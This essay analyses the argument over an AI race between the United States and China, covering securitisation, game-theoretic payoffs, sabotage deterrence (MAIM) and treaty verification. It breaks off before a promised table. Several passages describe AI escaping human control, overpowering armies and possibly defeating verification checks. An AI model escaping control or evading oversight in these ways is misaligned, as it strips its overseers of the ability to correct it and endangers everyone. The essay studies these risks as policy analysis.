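Futerman took his historical evidence from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto on why states fail to deal with threats to human survival. Buzan and Wæver had used the word "macrosecuritisation" for attempts to protect something larger than a state. Sears studied attempts to protect humanity as a whole. He called an attempt a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to be heard described a threat and proposed a way out, but states did too little to remove it.

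Sears found two competing stories. In one, a new technology threatens everyone, so countries should restrain themselves together. In the other, it threatens the nation because a rival might get it first. Sears argued that attempts to protect humanity fail when the second story prevails among the great powers, because they fear one another more than they fear the shared danger. Futerman thought "Situational Awareness" was a clear example of the second story.

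Futerman listed ten attempts from the thesis, including efforts on nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, global warming and the loss of biodiversity. Sears's detailed case studies cover only three:

| Case | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | 1942–1946 | The United States proposed an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not give up the bomb while the Americans still had theirs. |
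| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968–1972 | The superpowers agreed to ban an entire class of weapons. |
| Artificial intelligence | From 2014 | The outcome was still open when Sears finished the thesis. |

The atomic case fits the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. The Soviet Union had good reason to refuse an agreement that would have left its rival with the only atomic bombs, whichever story Soviet leaders believed. Futerman partly accepted this and drew some hope from it, because no one has superintelligence yet, so neither country would be giving up a weapon that the other already had.

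The Biological Weapons Convention shows that great powers could agree to restrain themselves even during the Cold War. But it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly went on to build a huge biological weapons programme. The convention is therefore evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim that rivals will never sign such a treaty, but it supports his claim that they will cheat.

Two finished cases can't establish a general law, and it is hard to tell causes from effects in either. Sears identified three influences on which story prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups promoting each story, and leaders' beliefs about the threats they face. Writers such as Aschenbrenner can affect the last two. But if an unstable balance of power makes leaders fear their rivals, it may produce both the nationalist story and the failure to cooperate. The story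 would then be partly a result of that instability, and a more cautious essay would have changed less than Futerman thought.

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) wrote that every attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity had failed, and that existing explanations were unconvincing. They suggested the reason might be how people think about time, since anyone who makes such a claim is asking people to imagine that humanity's time could run out. If so, cooperation would be difficult even between friendly countries.

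### Races that one side only imagined

Governments have believed before that they were in a race when their rival was hardly competing. Futerman gave two examples and cited a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in which Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned policymakers to be wary of claims about new arms races.

The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany never came close to building one, and Allied investigators had established this by late 1944, but the Americans carried on and used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that several scientists on the Manhattan Project later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress.

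The other example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Americans were ahead, but they went on to build hundreds more missiles.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The Americans' mistake was to continue as before once there was no longer a reason for that fear. In the missile gap, the Soviet Union did have missiles, but American officials overestimated how many. In both cases better information existed or arrived within a few years, but by then each project had too much support to stop.

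China's position in AI is different from Germany's in 1944. Chinese companies have built models that anyone can download and test, so the United States is not imagining their abilities. If Americans are making a similar mistake, it is about what the Chinese government intends, which cannot be observed directly.

Some people also gain from such mistakes. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies that lobby on China with earlier groups that had privileged access to information, benefited from competition and exaggerated foreign threats. Futerman gave the example of the physicist Edward Teller. Aschenbrenner had likened his own circle to Teller, Szilard and Oppenheimer. In the 1980s, when the United States was planning a missile defence system, Teller helped convince officials of claims about Soviet capabilities that turned out to be untrue.

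### Ó hÉigeartaigh on rhetoric and reality

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, warned about the language of a race long before Aschenbrenner published his essays. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, noted that this language was becoming more common, in military discussions and elsewhere. They thought it partly reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they considered the risks of the language separately from those of a real race, since either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance.

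Ó hÉigeartaigh went much further in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a writer who makes the same case, arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

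The Transformer article traces the origins of the race story, drawing on research its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. According to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. By 2025 lobbyists were using the same argument to oppose state AI laws, as a critical Lawfare article described.

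This is strong evidence that companies found the story useful. It doesn't show that the story was false, and the Transformer journalist accepted that some of the people telling it believed it. The case against a race with China also relies heavily on a few researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors wrote most of the detailed research, and Rendall and colleagues cite it repeatedly. The strongest independent support comes from China's own plans and from specialists such as Sheehan and Chan.

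Others besides Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to the way Americans talked about China. A review by He and Heeks of writing on an "AI cold war" found that the idea came largely from people who treated AI as a matter of national security. Critics told them, in effect, that such talk exaggerated what China could do and encouraged both countries to militarise AI. These are separate claims, since someone could agree that the talk was harmful and still think that China was racing.

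### What defenders of the warning can say

One reply is that Aschenbrenner could not have started the rivalry, because it is older than the argument. In 2017, China announced its plan to lead the world in AI. The United States imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and 20 months before "Situational Awareness".

The reply works well against the charge that he started the race, but much less well against the charge that people worried about AGI helped to start it. Transformer traces the chip controls partly to officials who expected AGI to arrive soon and to give its first owner a lasting advantage. Jason Matheny, who worked on the controls, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded, had funded the research centre that several of these officials came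 from. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, also funds Transformer. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that a government can control AI by controlling computing power.

So the ideas behind "Situational Awareness" had influenced American policy towards China before anyone read the essays. But this connection between people and ideas can't show how much fears about AGI contributed to the export controls. Officials also wanted to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military, and might have imposed much the same controls without considering superintelligence.

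Another reply is that a person who gives an accurate warning is not to blame for what others do with it. A reader responding to Futerman wrote that Aschenbrenner's claims were empirical, and that anyone who thought them wrong should explain why. If China really was going to race, keeping quiet for fear of sounding hostile would have been reckless.

But a forecast about a rival's behaviour, unlike one about the weather, can help to make itself true. Suppose, for illustration, that China would have had a 30% chance of racing if Americans had never talked about it, and that years of such talk raised the chance to 60%. If China then raced, the forecast would look correct, but in half of such cases China would not have raced without the talk. The essays in a Bennett School (2026) collection from Cambridge warn of this, arguing that the idea of a race gets its power less from being accurate than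 from becoming self-fulfilling.

Aschenbrenner could answer that private warnings would have achieved little, because he wanted the public and Congress to support an enormous programme. He could still have made the warning conditional. A government can prepare for a Chinese AGI project, watch for signs of one and tell Chinese leaders that it will hold back if they do the same. That would give China a reason not to start, while predicting an inevitable race does not.

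Defenders can also say that China may be hiding its aims, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme and the United States hid the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that intelligence agencies could look for a hidden AI effort by estimating data centres' electricity use from power grid data, tracking smuggled chips, and following the most important researchers and companies. A large training run would be hard to hide from all these methods, but a small team working with a stolen model might escape notice.

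Secrecy is a reason to look harder for evidence of a race, but it can't count as that evidence. If officials treated China's silence about AGI as proof that it was hiding something, and its talk about AGI as proof that it was racing, nothing China did could change their minds. Kuiken's assumption that the United States should always expect to be surprised comes close to this reasoning.

### How to tell a description from a cause

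Evidence about timing, motives and responses would help to separate a race that Americans described from one that they helped to cause.

| Evidence | If China was racing anyway | If American words or policies pushed it |
|---|---|---|
| When Chinese leaders decided to fund AGI | Before the American controls and essays | Soon after them |
| What officials say to one another | They want AGI for its own advantages | They cite American plans as the reason |
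| Where the best chips go | To a few very large projects, whatever Washington does | To such projects only after American moves |
| What happens when American pressure eases | The effort continues | The effort slackens |

The evidence from timing is mixed. The 2017 plan came well before the American essays and controls, but it aimed at leadership in AI generally. The 2026 plan, which includes a line about exploring AGI, came after them. But Chinese engineers and officials had also seen ChatGPT, and that alone may have persuaded them that AGI was possible. AlphaGo's victory in 2017 had a similar effect, and impressive technology can start a race even if nobody talks about one.

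There is little public evidence of what Chinese officials say among themselves. The most direct testimony comes from Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, who was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI plan. The plan opened by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes the mechanism Futerman and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, in which hawks in one country strengthen hawks in the other.

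The Chinese Communist Party's list of industries of the future also includes quantum technology, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and 6G mobile networks, though American writers have not claimed that any of these will let one country rule the world. China's interest in AI would therefore probably have existed without the American argument. An AGI project with far more money, secrecy and central control than these other industries have would be much better evidence of a race.

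The United States has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If American pressure was the main reason for China's drive towards self-reliance, the drive might be expected to slow. In December 2026 China's industry ministry still listed high-performance chips among the technologies it would concentrate on. But the drive could continue even if American pressure started it, because a government that has lost its supply once has good reason to keep building its own chips after sales resume.

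## Does the case for racing defeat itself?

The argument over China's intentions would matter less if a race were a mistake even against a determined rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman tried to show this from the premises of people who wanted to race. They granted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival, but argued that a government that believes both things should want to avoid a race.

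The conclusion depends on the premise that superintelligence would decide wars. Someone who doubts this need not accept the conclusion, but also has much less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman distinguished a race to superintelligence from the more common aim of staying ahead of China in technology generally, which they thought the United States could pursue without such a race. Their criticism applies to Aschenbrenner's programme and to Amodei's plan for military superiority, but much less to Altman's case for data centres and export rules.

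To win the race, a state would have to finish its project before a rival attacked, keep control of the system it built, and then prevent whoever ran that system from seizing power at home.

### Attack by a threatened rival

In a joint statement in 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, so that each side could still retaliate. Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", which also depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. If superintelligence let the United States disable China's nuclear forces, China would permanently lose the protection of being able to retaliate.

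Katzke and Futerman concluded that China or Russia might rationally attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. The attacker could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons, and gamble that Washington would not start an all-out nuclear war in reply. The attacker's leaders would know what to expect if they did nothing, because Amodei has published his hope for an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman also cited a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

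They considered three ways in which the United States might race without provoking an attack, and rejected them all:

- **Its rivals might not realise how much superintelligence matters.** But then they would not be racing, and the Americans would have no reason to hurry.
- **It might hide its progress.** But a rival could watch its electricity use, building work, supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
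- **Its rivals might hold back because they expected to win.** But the race would then be so close that nobody could spare time for safety, which was one of the main reasons for wanting a lead.

Espionage creates a similar problem. Theft could wipe out the American lead, but if American security is good enough to prevent it, China may see an attack as its only way to avoid defeat. Aschenbrenner's plan to gather the researchers at a secure site would make theft harder, but an attacker would also need to hit fewer targets.

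The point about secrecy is weaker than the others. A rival can see that a data centre exists without knowing how capable the AI inside it is. That uncertainty might make China miss the moment to attack, but it would also make China more likely to attack too early, against a project nowhere near superintelligence.

The historical evidence is mixed. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States between 1945 and 1949, when only the Americans had the atomic bomb. It spied on the Manhattan Project and built its own bomb. Governments have bombed the nuclear facilities of weaker states, but no nuclear power has bombed another's weapons laboratories. Still, the arms race that followed the American monopoly was extremely dangerous. President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial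 Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper.

### Losing control, and losing democracy

Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. They argued that the case for racing implies a greater risk than one would otherwise estimate. A system that could overpower any army would also threaten the country that built it. Anyone who expects superintelligence to defeat China's armed forces cannot consistently expect America's to contain it if it escapes.

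A decisive advantage would also make losing control more likely. To provide that advantage, the first superintelligence would have to be stronger than every other state's armies and AI systems, even if rivals were close behind. That would take extremely rapid progress, such as an intelligence explosion. Methods that controlled one generation of AI might fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to invent new methods.

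Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that a country has a decisive advantage only while some group of its people remains in command of the AI. In their view, an intelligence explosion raises the chance that no human group will dominate the world, even though it might look like the quickest way for one country to do so.

Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a two-year lead on safety could work if rivals neither attacked nor caught up in that time, and if the leader slowed down while it was ahead. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war is a reason to doubt that rivals would wait.

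Even if the country avoided war and kept control of the system, there would still be the danger of a coup, which Aschenbrenner had also feared. The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as their country would have over China. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence would likewise need to obey constitutional principles that its operators could not override. Deciding on those principles would take public debate as well as engineering, and a hurried, secret project would leave little room for that debate.

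Some rulers would not see this last danger, the threat to democracy, as a reason to avoid a race. War and runaway AI threaten any government's survival, so even a selfish leader has reason to avoid them. But a leader who wanted unchecked power would welcome the chance to get it, and China is not a liberal democracy in the first place. The threat to democracy therefore gives American citizens a strong reason to oppose a race, but we have little reason to expect it to deter governments.

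### How much trust would restraint require?

Katzke and Futerman described how a government could understand the dangers and race anyway. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system, which would threaten human survival. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers that equally bad, because China would either lose control itself or gain a decisive military advantage. A government concerned only with its own survival will build, since a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk.

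A verified agreement makes holding back safer than building if it makes China's project unlikely enough. Suppose inspections cut the chance that China builds superintelligence from 20% to 5%. That is lower than the 10% risk that building would still carry.

The example also leaves out the other dangers of racing. If the project carried a 15% risk of a catastrophic war as well, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%, leaving a total risk of 23.5%. The government should then hold back even without an agreement.

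Someone who favours racing can change the numbers too. If the government thought it had only a 1% chance of losing control, an agreement would have to push the chance of a Chinese project below 1%. Confidence in alignment therefore makes an agreement harder to sustain, because even a small risk of cheating would seem worse than the risk of going ahead.

Katzke and Futerman thought cooperation could rest on self-interest alone, and they used game theory to explain why. Nobody in the example needs to put humanity before country, as the physicist Arthur Compton did during the Manhattan Project. When scientists discussed whether an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

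In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman thought superintelligence was a trust dilemma and illustrated it with these payoffs, in which higher numbers are better:

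| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

The table printed in the paper shows 2,0 where the row player cooperates and the column player defects, and 0,2 in the opposite case. Readers normally take the first number as the row player's payoff. On that reading, a state that held back alone would get 2 and its racing rival 0, so holding back would always be best and there would be no dilemma. The numbers fit the paper's explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first, as the table above assumes.

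With these payoffs, restraint requires very little trust. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. If the United States holds back, its expected payoff is 10*p*. If it races, its expected payoff is 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which happens when *p* is greater than one in nine, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore thought that both countries could cooperate even if verification was far from perfect.

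### What winning alone would be worth

The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman thought a state would gain little by winning alone. They valued it at 2, compared with 10 for mutual restraint, because the winner would have risked war, loss of control and tyranny. If winning alone is worth *T*, the United States should hold back only when the chance that China will do the same is greater than 1/(11 − *T*).

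| Value of winning alone | When holding back pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | If the chance of Chinese restraint is above 11% |
| 6 | Above 20% |
| 9 | Above 50% |
| 10 | Never better, and equally good only if Chinese restraint is certain |
| More than 10 | Never |

Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather win alone than live with mutual restraint, so each would race even if it were sure the other would not. Whether superintelligence creates a trust dilemma therefore depends on a judgement about how good victory would be. One online commenter on the paper pointed out that mutual restraint might be best for the citizens of both countries while winning alone was best for one of the governments.

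Katzke and Futerman gave victory a low value partly because they assumed that states mainly want to survive. If so, mutual restraint already offers survival, and winning adds little except danger. A government that wanted to spread its political system, or to gain the cures and wealth that Amodei expected from AI, would value winning much more. Companies might also push their governments to race for commercial reasons that are not included in the table.

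How bad it is to be left behind also matters. In the original table, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, only slightly less than the 1 it would get if both raced. Someone as worried about Chinese domination as Aschenbrenner might change that 0 to −10. The United States would then need to be more than 58% confident that China would hold back for holding back to be its better choice, even if winning alone were still worth only 2.

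Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum began with a prisoner's dilemma, which they thought represented the racers' view. Each side got 3 if neither raced, 2 if both did, 4 for racing alone and 0 for not racing while the other did. They lowered the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage might never arrive. They concluded that racing was no longer the dominant strategy.

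Strictly, racing still has an edge at that point. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It should therefore race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. Another reason to hold back, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued, is that one country's choice affects the other's. A state that races persuades its rival to race too, while one that holds back can use diplomacy, sanctions or deterrence to keep its rival from starting.

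Of these writers, Tegmark saw the least value in winning by itself. In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which everyone loses if anyone reaches the finish line. He thought companies would build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. If he was right, it would not matter which country built it first, because neither would be in charge afterwards.

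Tegmark challenged his opponents to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He didn't accept that a company might be keeping a good plan secret for commercial reasons. Even a company that lost the race would be better off if its competitors could control their AGI, so it would want them to have the plan.

Under Tegmark's assumptions, a state should not build AGI even if it does not trust its rival. But holding back would not save it if the rival went ahead. A commenter on the essay made the same point after Tegmark quoted the film *WarGames*, replying that the only winning move was an agreement, which was quite different from not playing.

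Tegmark thought each country could take the first step on its own. He wanted governments to allow "tool AI", controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals, as long as it met national safety standards. Companies would have to hold back AGI until they could show that it was safe, as drug companies must with new medicines. He wanted numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% an hour. The United States and China would adopt such rules to protect themselves, then work together to impose them on everyone else.

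This would give both countries most of what they want from AI if people can separate tools from AGI. But the boundary is hard to draw because companies keep adding abilities to the same systems. The plan also works only if both governments share his pessimism about control. A government that thought control was nearly solved would set a lower standard or hurry to meet it, and the payoffs would again look like those of a race.

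Other critics argued that even an AI that obeyed its owners would not give them permanent dominance. The losers would have strong reasons to work together, steal the winner's technology and wait for a mistake. American supremacy after 1991 did not stop China from becoming a rival. This is a strong objection to Amodei's hope that a temporary lead would become a lasting one, but it doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner, because if superintelligence really made resistance impossible, the winner's rule might be stable as well as unjust.

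### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expected rivals to attack a project that threatened them, but they thought governments could use the threat of attack as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state could expect to dominate the world through AI, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

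They described how a government could escalate its response, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They suggested building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. They most wanted to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

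Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack before its rival can finish its system. Such an attack would be close to the war that Katzke and Futerman feared, except that both sides would discuss in advance what might provoke it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives in must stop its project, so it loses little by carrying on even if the project is then sabotaged, and it wins if the sabotage fails. To change that calculation, its rival would have to threaten more than the project itself, which would increase the risk of war.

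Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that threats could help even if they did not stop a determined state. The state would have to protect its data centres with money it could otherwise have spent on research. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods could also steer it towards safer ones. Hendrycks and Khoja believed that a state that foresaw these effects would not make an all-out bid for dominance, but that seems less certain if its leaders think their survival depends on winning.

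Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has campaigned against the rapid development of smarter-than-human AI, doubted that sabotage would do enough damage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a company can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In simulated AI races, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either.

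Hendrycks and Khoja thought AI companies were much more exposed than this suggests. Their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, their security is poor, and a powerful state could block their supply of advanced chips for months or years. Such a delay would matter a great deal if it gave governments time to negotiate. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expected the companies to become less exposed as better algorithms and hardware reduced the need for big data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets.

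Critics also asked what would trigger an attack. MIRI argued that automated AI research is almost the last moment to react, and that a rival could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

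But a rival's progress in AI may not be as easy to notice as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that American spies might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. If each side feared that the other was about to attack, either might strike first.

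Arnold added that spying could increase the danger, because a government that watches its rival's research can also steal it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised many of the same objections. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also found it unclear whether Hendrycks and his colleagues were predicting that states would behave this way or recommending that they should. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project had the same ambiguity.

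Hendrycks and Khoja replied that many of these dangers come from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposal, but in making it they also concede that a race is dangerous, since a state that tried to win would face the same mistaken attacks with no agreed way to limit them.

Some researchers at RAND proposed making each country less vulnerable instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) wanted to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilised nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise preferred mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. If a country could survive a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to panic or attack.

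These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only if data centres remain vulnerable to sabotage. Resilience also makes sense if the second country to build AGI can recover, but it would help little if the first gained the irresistible advantage that Aschenbrenner predicted.

### Could anyone verify a treaty?

Inspections can deter the breakout that Aschenbrenner feared, even if winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, winning alone is worth 20, and inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *d*. If they do, both sides race and get 1 each. The expected value of cheating is 20(1 − *d*) + *d*, which is less than 10 when *d* is greater than 10/19, or about 53%.

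| Value of winning alone | Chance of catching a cheat in time that would make cheating a bad bet |
|---|---|
| 12 | Above 18% |
| 20 | Above 53% |
| 100 | Above 91% |

A prisoner's dilemma therefore does not rule out a treaty, but how good the inspectors must be depends on the prize and the speed of the final steps. Inspectors with a 20% chance of finding a secret project each month would have about a 74% chance of finding it within six months, but only a 20% chance if the project needed just one month. A ban on only the last step would be very hard to enforce, so an agreement would have to set limits much earlier.

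Katzke and Futerman thought a lack of political will was a bigger obstacle than technology. They drew on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control treaties are rare. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they may learn secrets that endanger it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread in the economy and the armed forces.

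AI in general fails on both counts. Katzke and Futerman argued that a superintelligence project would be different because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. A state could also keep the chips that run its military AI apart from those used for training, so inspectors would not have to see the military chips. They thought rational governments might come to trust each other without much enforcement, since the danger of war would discourage cheating.

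Katzke and Futerman were probably too optimistic about how easily inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from other AI development. Companies build more capable AI by improving products that people already use, so there may be no obvious boundary between an ordinary model and a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged in a footnote that control would become harder if companies could train superintelligence across many sites or with far less computing power. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is another reason not to rely on trust alone.

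Later research supports their view that inspectors could combine several methods, but not their confidence that data centres would be easy to spot. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a hidden data centre would be difficult to find, and governments should track the chips instead. Tracking would be easier if a few companies continued to make nearly all advanced chips.

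*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks that would cover one another's weaknesses. Satellites could look for the heat from undeclared data centres, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Inspectors could also examine the designs of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants, to make sure there were no secret rooms full of chips. Cameras would show whether anyone had removed or tampered with the equipment.

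Many of these checks would work less well if a company spread its training over many small sites. Records of who owned each chip and protection for whistleblowers could still work. A chip that disappeared from the records would be a warning sign wherever it went. But the records would help only with chips that inspectors had recorded, so governments would have to account for the ones already in use.

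*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large-scale AI training but let people keep using existing services such as ChatGPT. Inspectors would check what AI chips were doing, and could restrict the numerical precision of the chips' calculations to help distinguish AI from other work. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not confirm were complying, and inspectors would keep checking that those chips stayed off.

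This rule would prevent a government from benefiting when its activities were hard to inspect. It would also be expensive, because companies might have to leave useful chips idle even when nobody had cheated. A government that saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth would be reluctant to accept that cost, while one that feared losing control or being attacked might consider it small.

Governments could not put the whole system in place quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists methods that researchers need to start developing well before a treaty depends on them. It also warns that highly capable AI might find ways to defeat the checks. If so, a treaty would be easiest to enforce while AI was still too weak to help anyone cheat, but governments might not see an urgent need for one until later.

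## What does a race do to safety work?

Safety research and testing take time, and a close race leaves little of it. Aschenbrenner and Futerman agreed on that but disagreed about what a country would do if its lead were large enough to allow time for this work. Aschenbrenner expected it to use some of the lead for safety, while Futerman expected it to keep racing.

### The lead as a safety margin

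In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that an American project might have to slow down at critical moments of an intelligence explosion, for example by delaying six months to be more certain that the systems were safe. The project could also move a large share of its chips from making AI more capable to alignment research. Either step would let rivals gain ground, so he described it as a way to "cash in" part of the lead.

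A project with a two-year lead could wait six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a project with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Aschenbrenner thought that a country only two months ahead would almost certainly race through its own intelligence explosion without stopping, because it would fear the other side's.

This assumes that someone can use the lead to slow down. In mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind, so a six-month delay would have used up the whole lead. Even a long lead over China is little use to a company that would lose its customers to another American company within weeks of slowing down. Aschenbrenner's single government project would solve that problem, because it would control the whole national lead.

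Six months might also be far too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concluded that the United States would probably need an agreement with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he still wanted the United States to use its lead to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

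### Futerman's objection

Futerman doubted that a government would ever use its lead for safety. Officials would have to securitise AI, that is, treat it as a matter of national survival, to win a lead through a crash programme. They would then have to stop thinking that way while the programme was succeeding in order to use the lead for safety. He thought governments usually fail to make this kind of change, and cited the Manhattan Project and the missile gap as examples.

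Futerman also expected the wrong people to be in charge of a secret AI project. It might shut out critics, much as scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy lost influence after the Second World War to officials who saw the bomb as a national asset. He thought many safety measures, including companies' own commitments, could go ahead in ordinary politics without a race or a secret project.

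But security officials can care about safety when they fear the weapon as well as the enemy. From the 1960s, during its arms race with the Soviet Union, the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks. The locks did little to weaken its position in that race, whereas a six-month delay in AI development could weaken it a great deal. Futerman accepted that things might go differently if officials saw AGI itself as the threat. An official who feared losing control of the AI would have a reason to slow down even when ahead of China.

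### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the choice between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

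Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues called enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1, capability varies between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth the team's level of safety, which is the chance that its AI will work. But the cut also adds a point of risk in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as its safety is above 50%, so both teams end up at 50%.

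With two teams, the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50% if both had taken full precautions. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so it loses less by cutting corners, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 20%.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when capability varies between 0 and 1:

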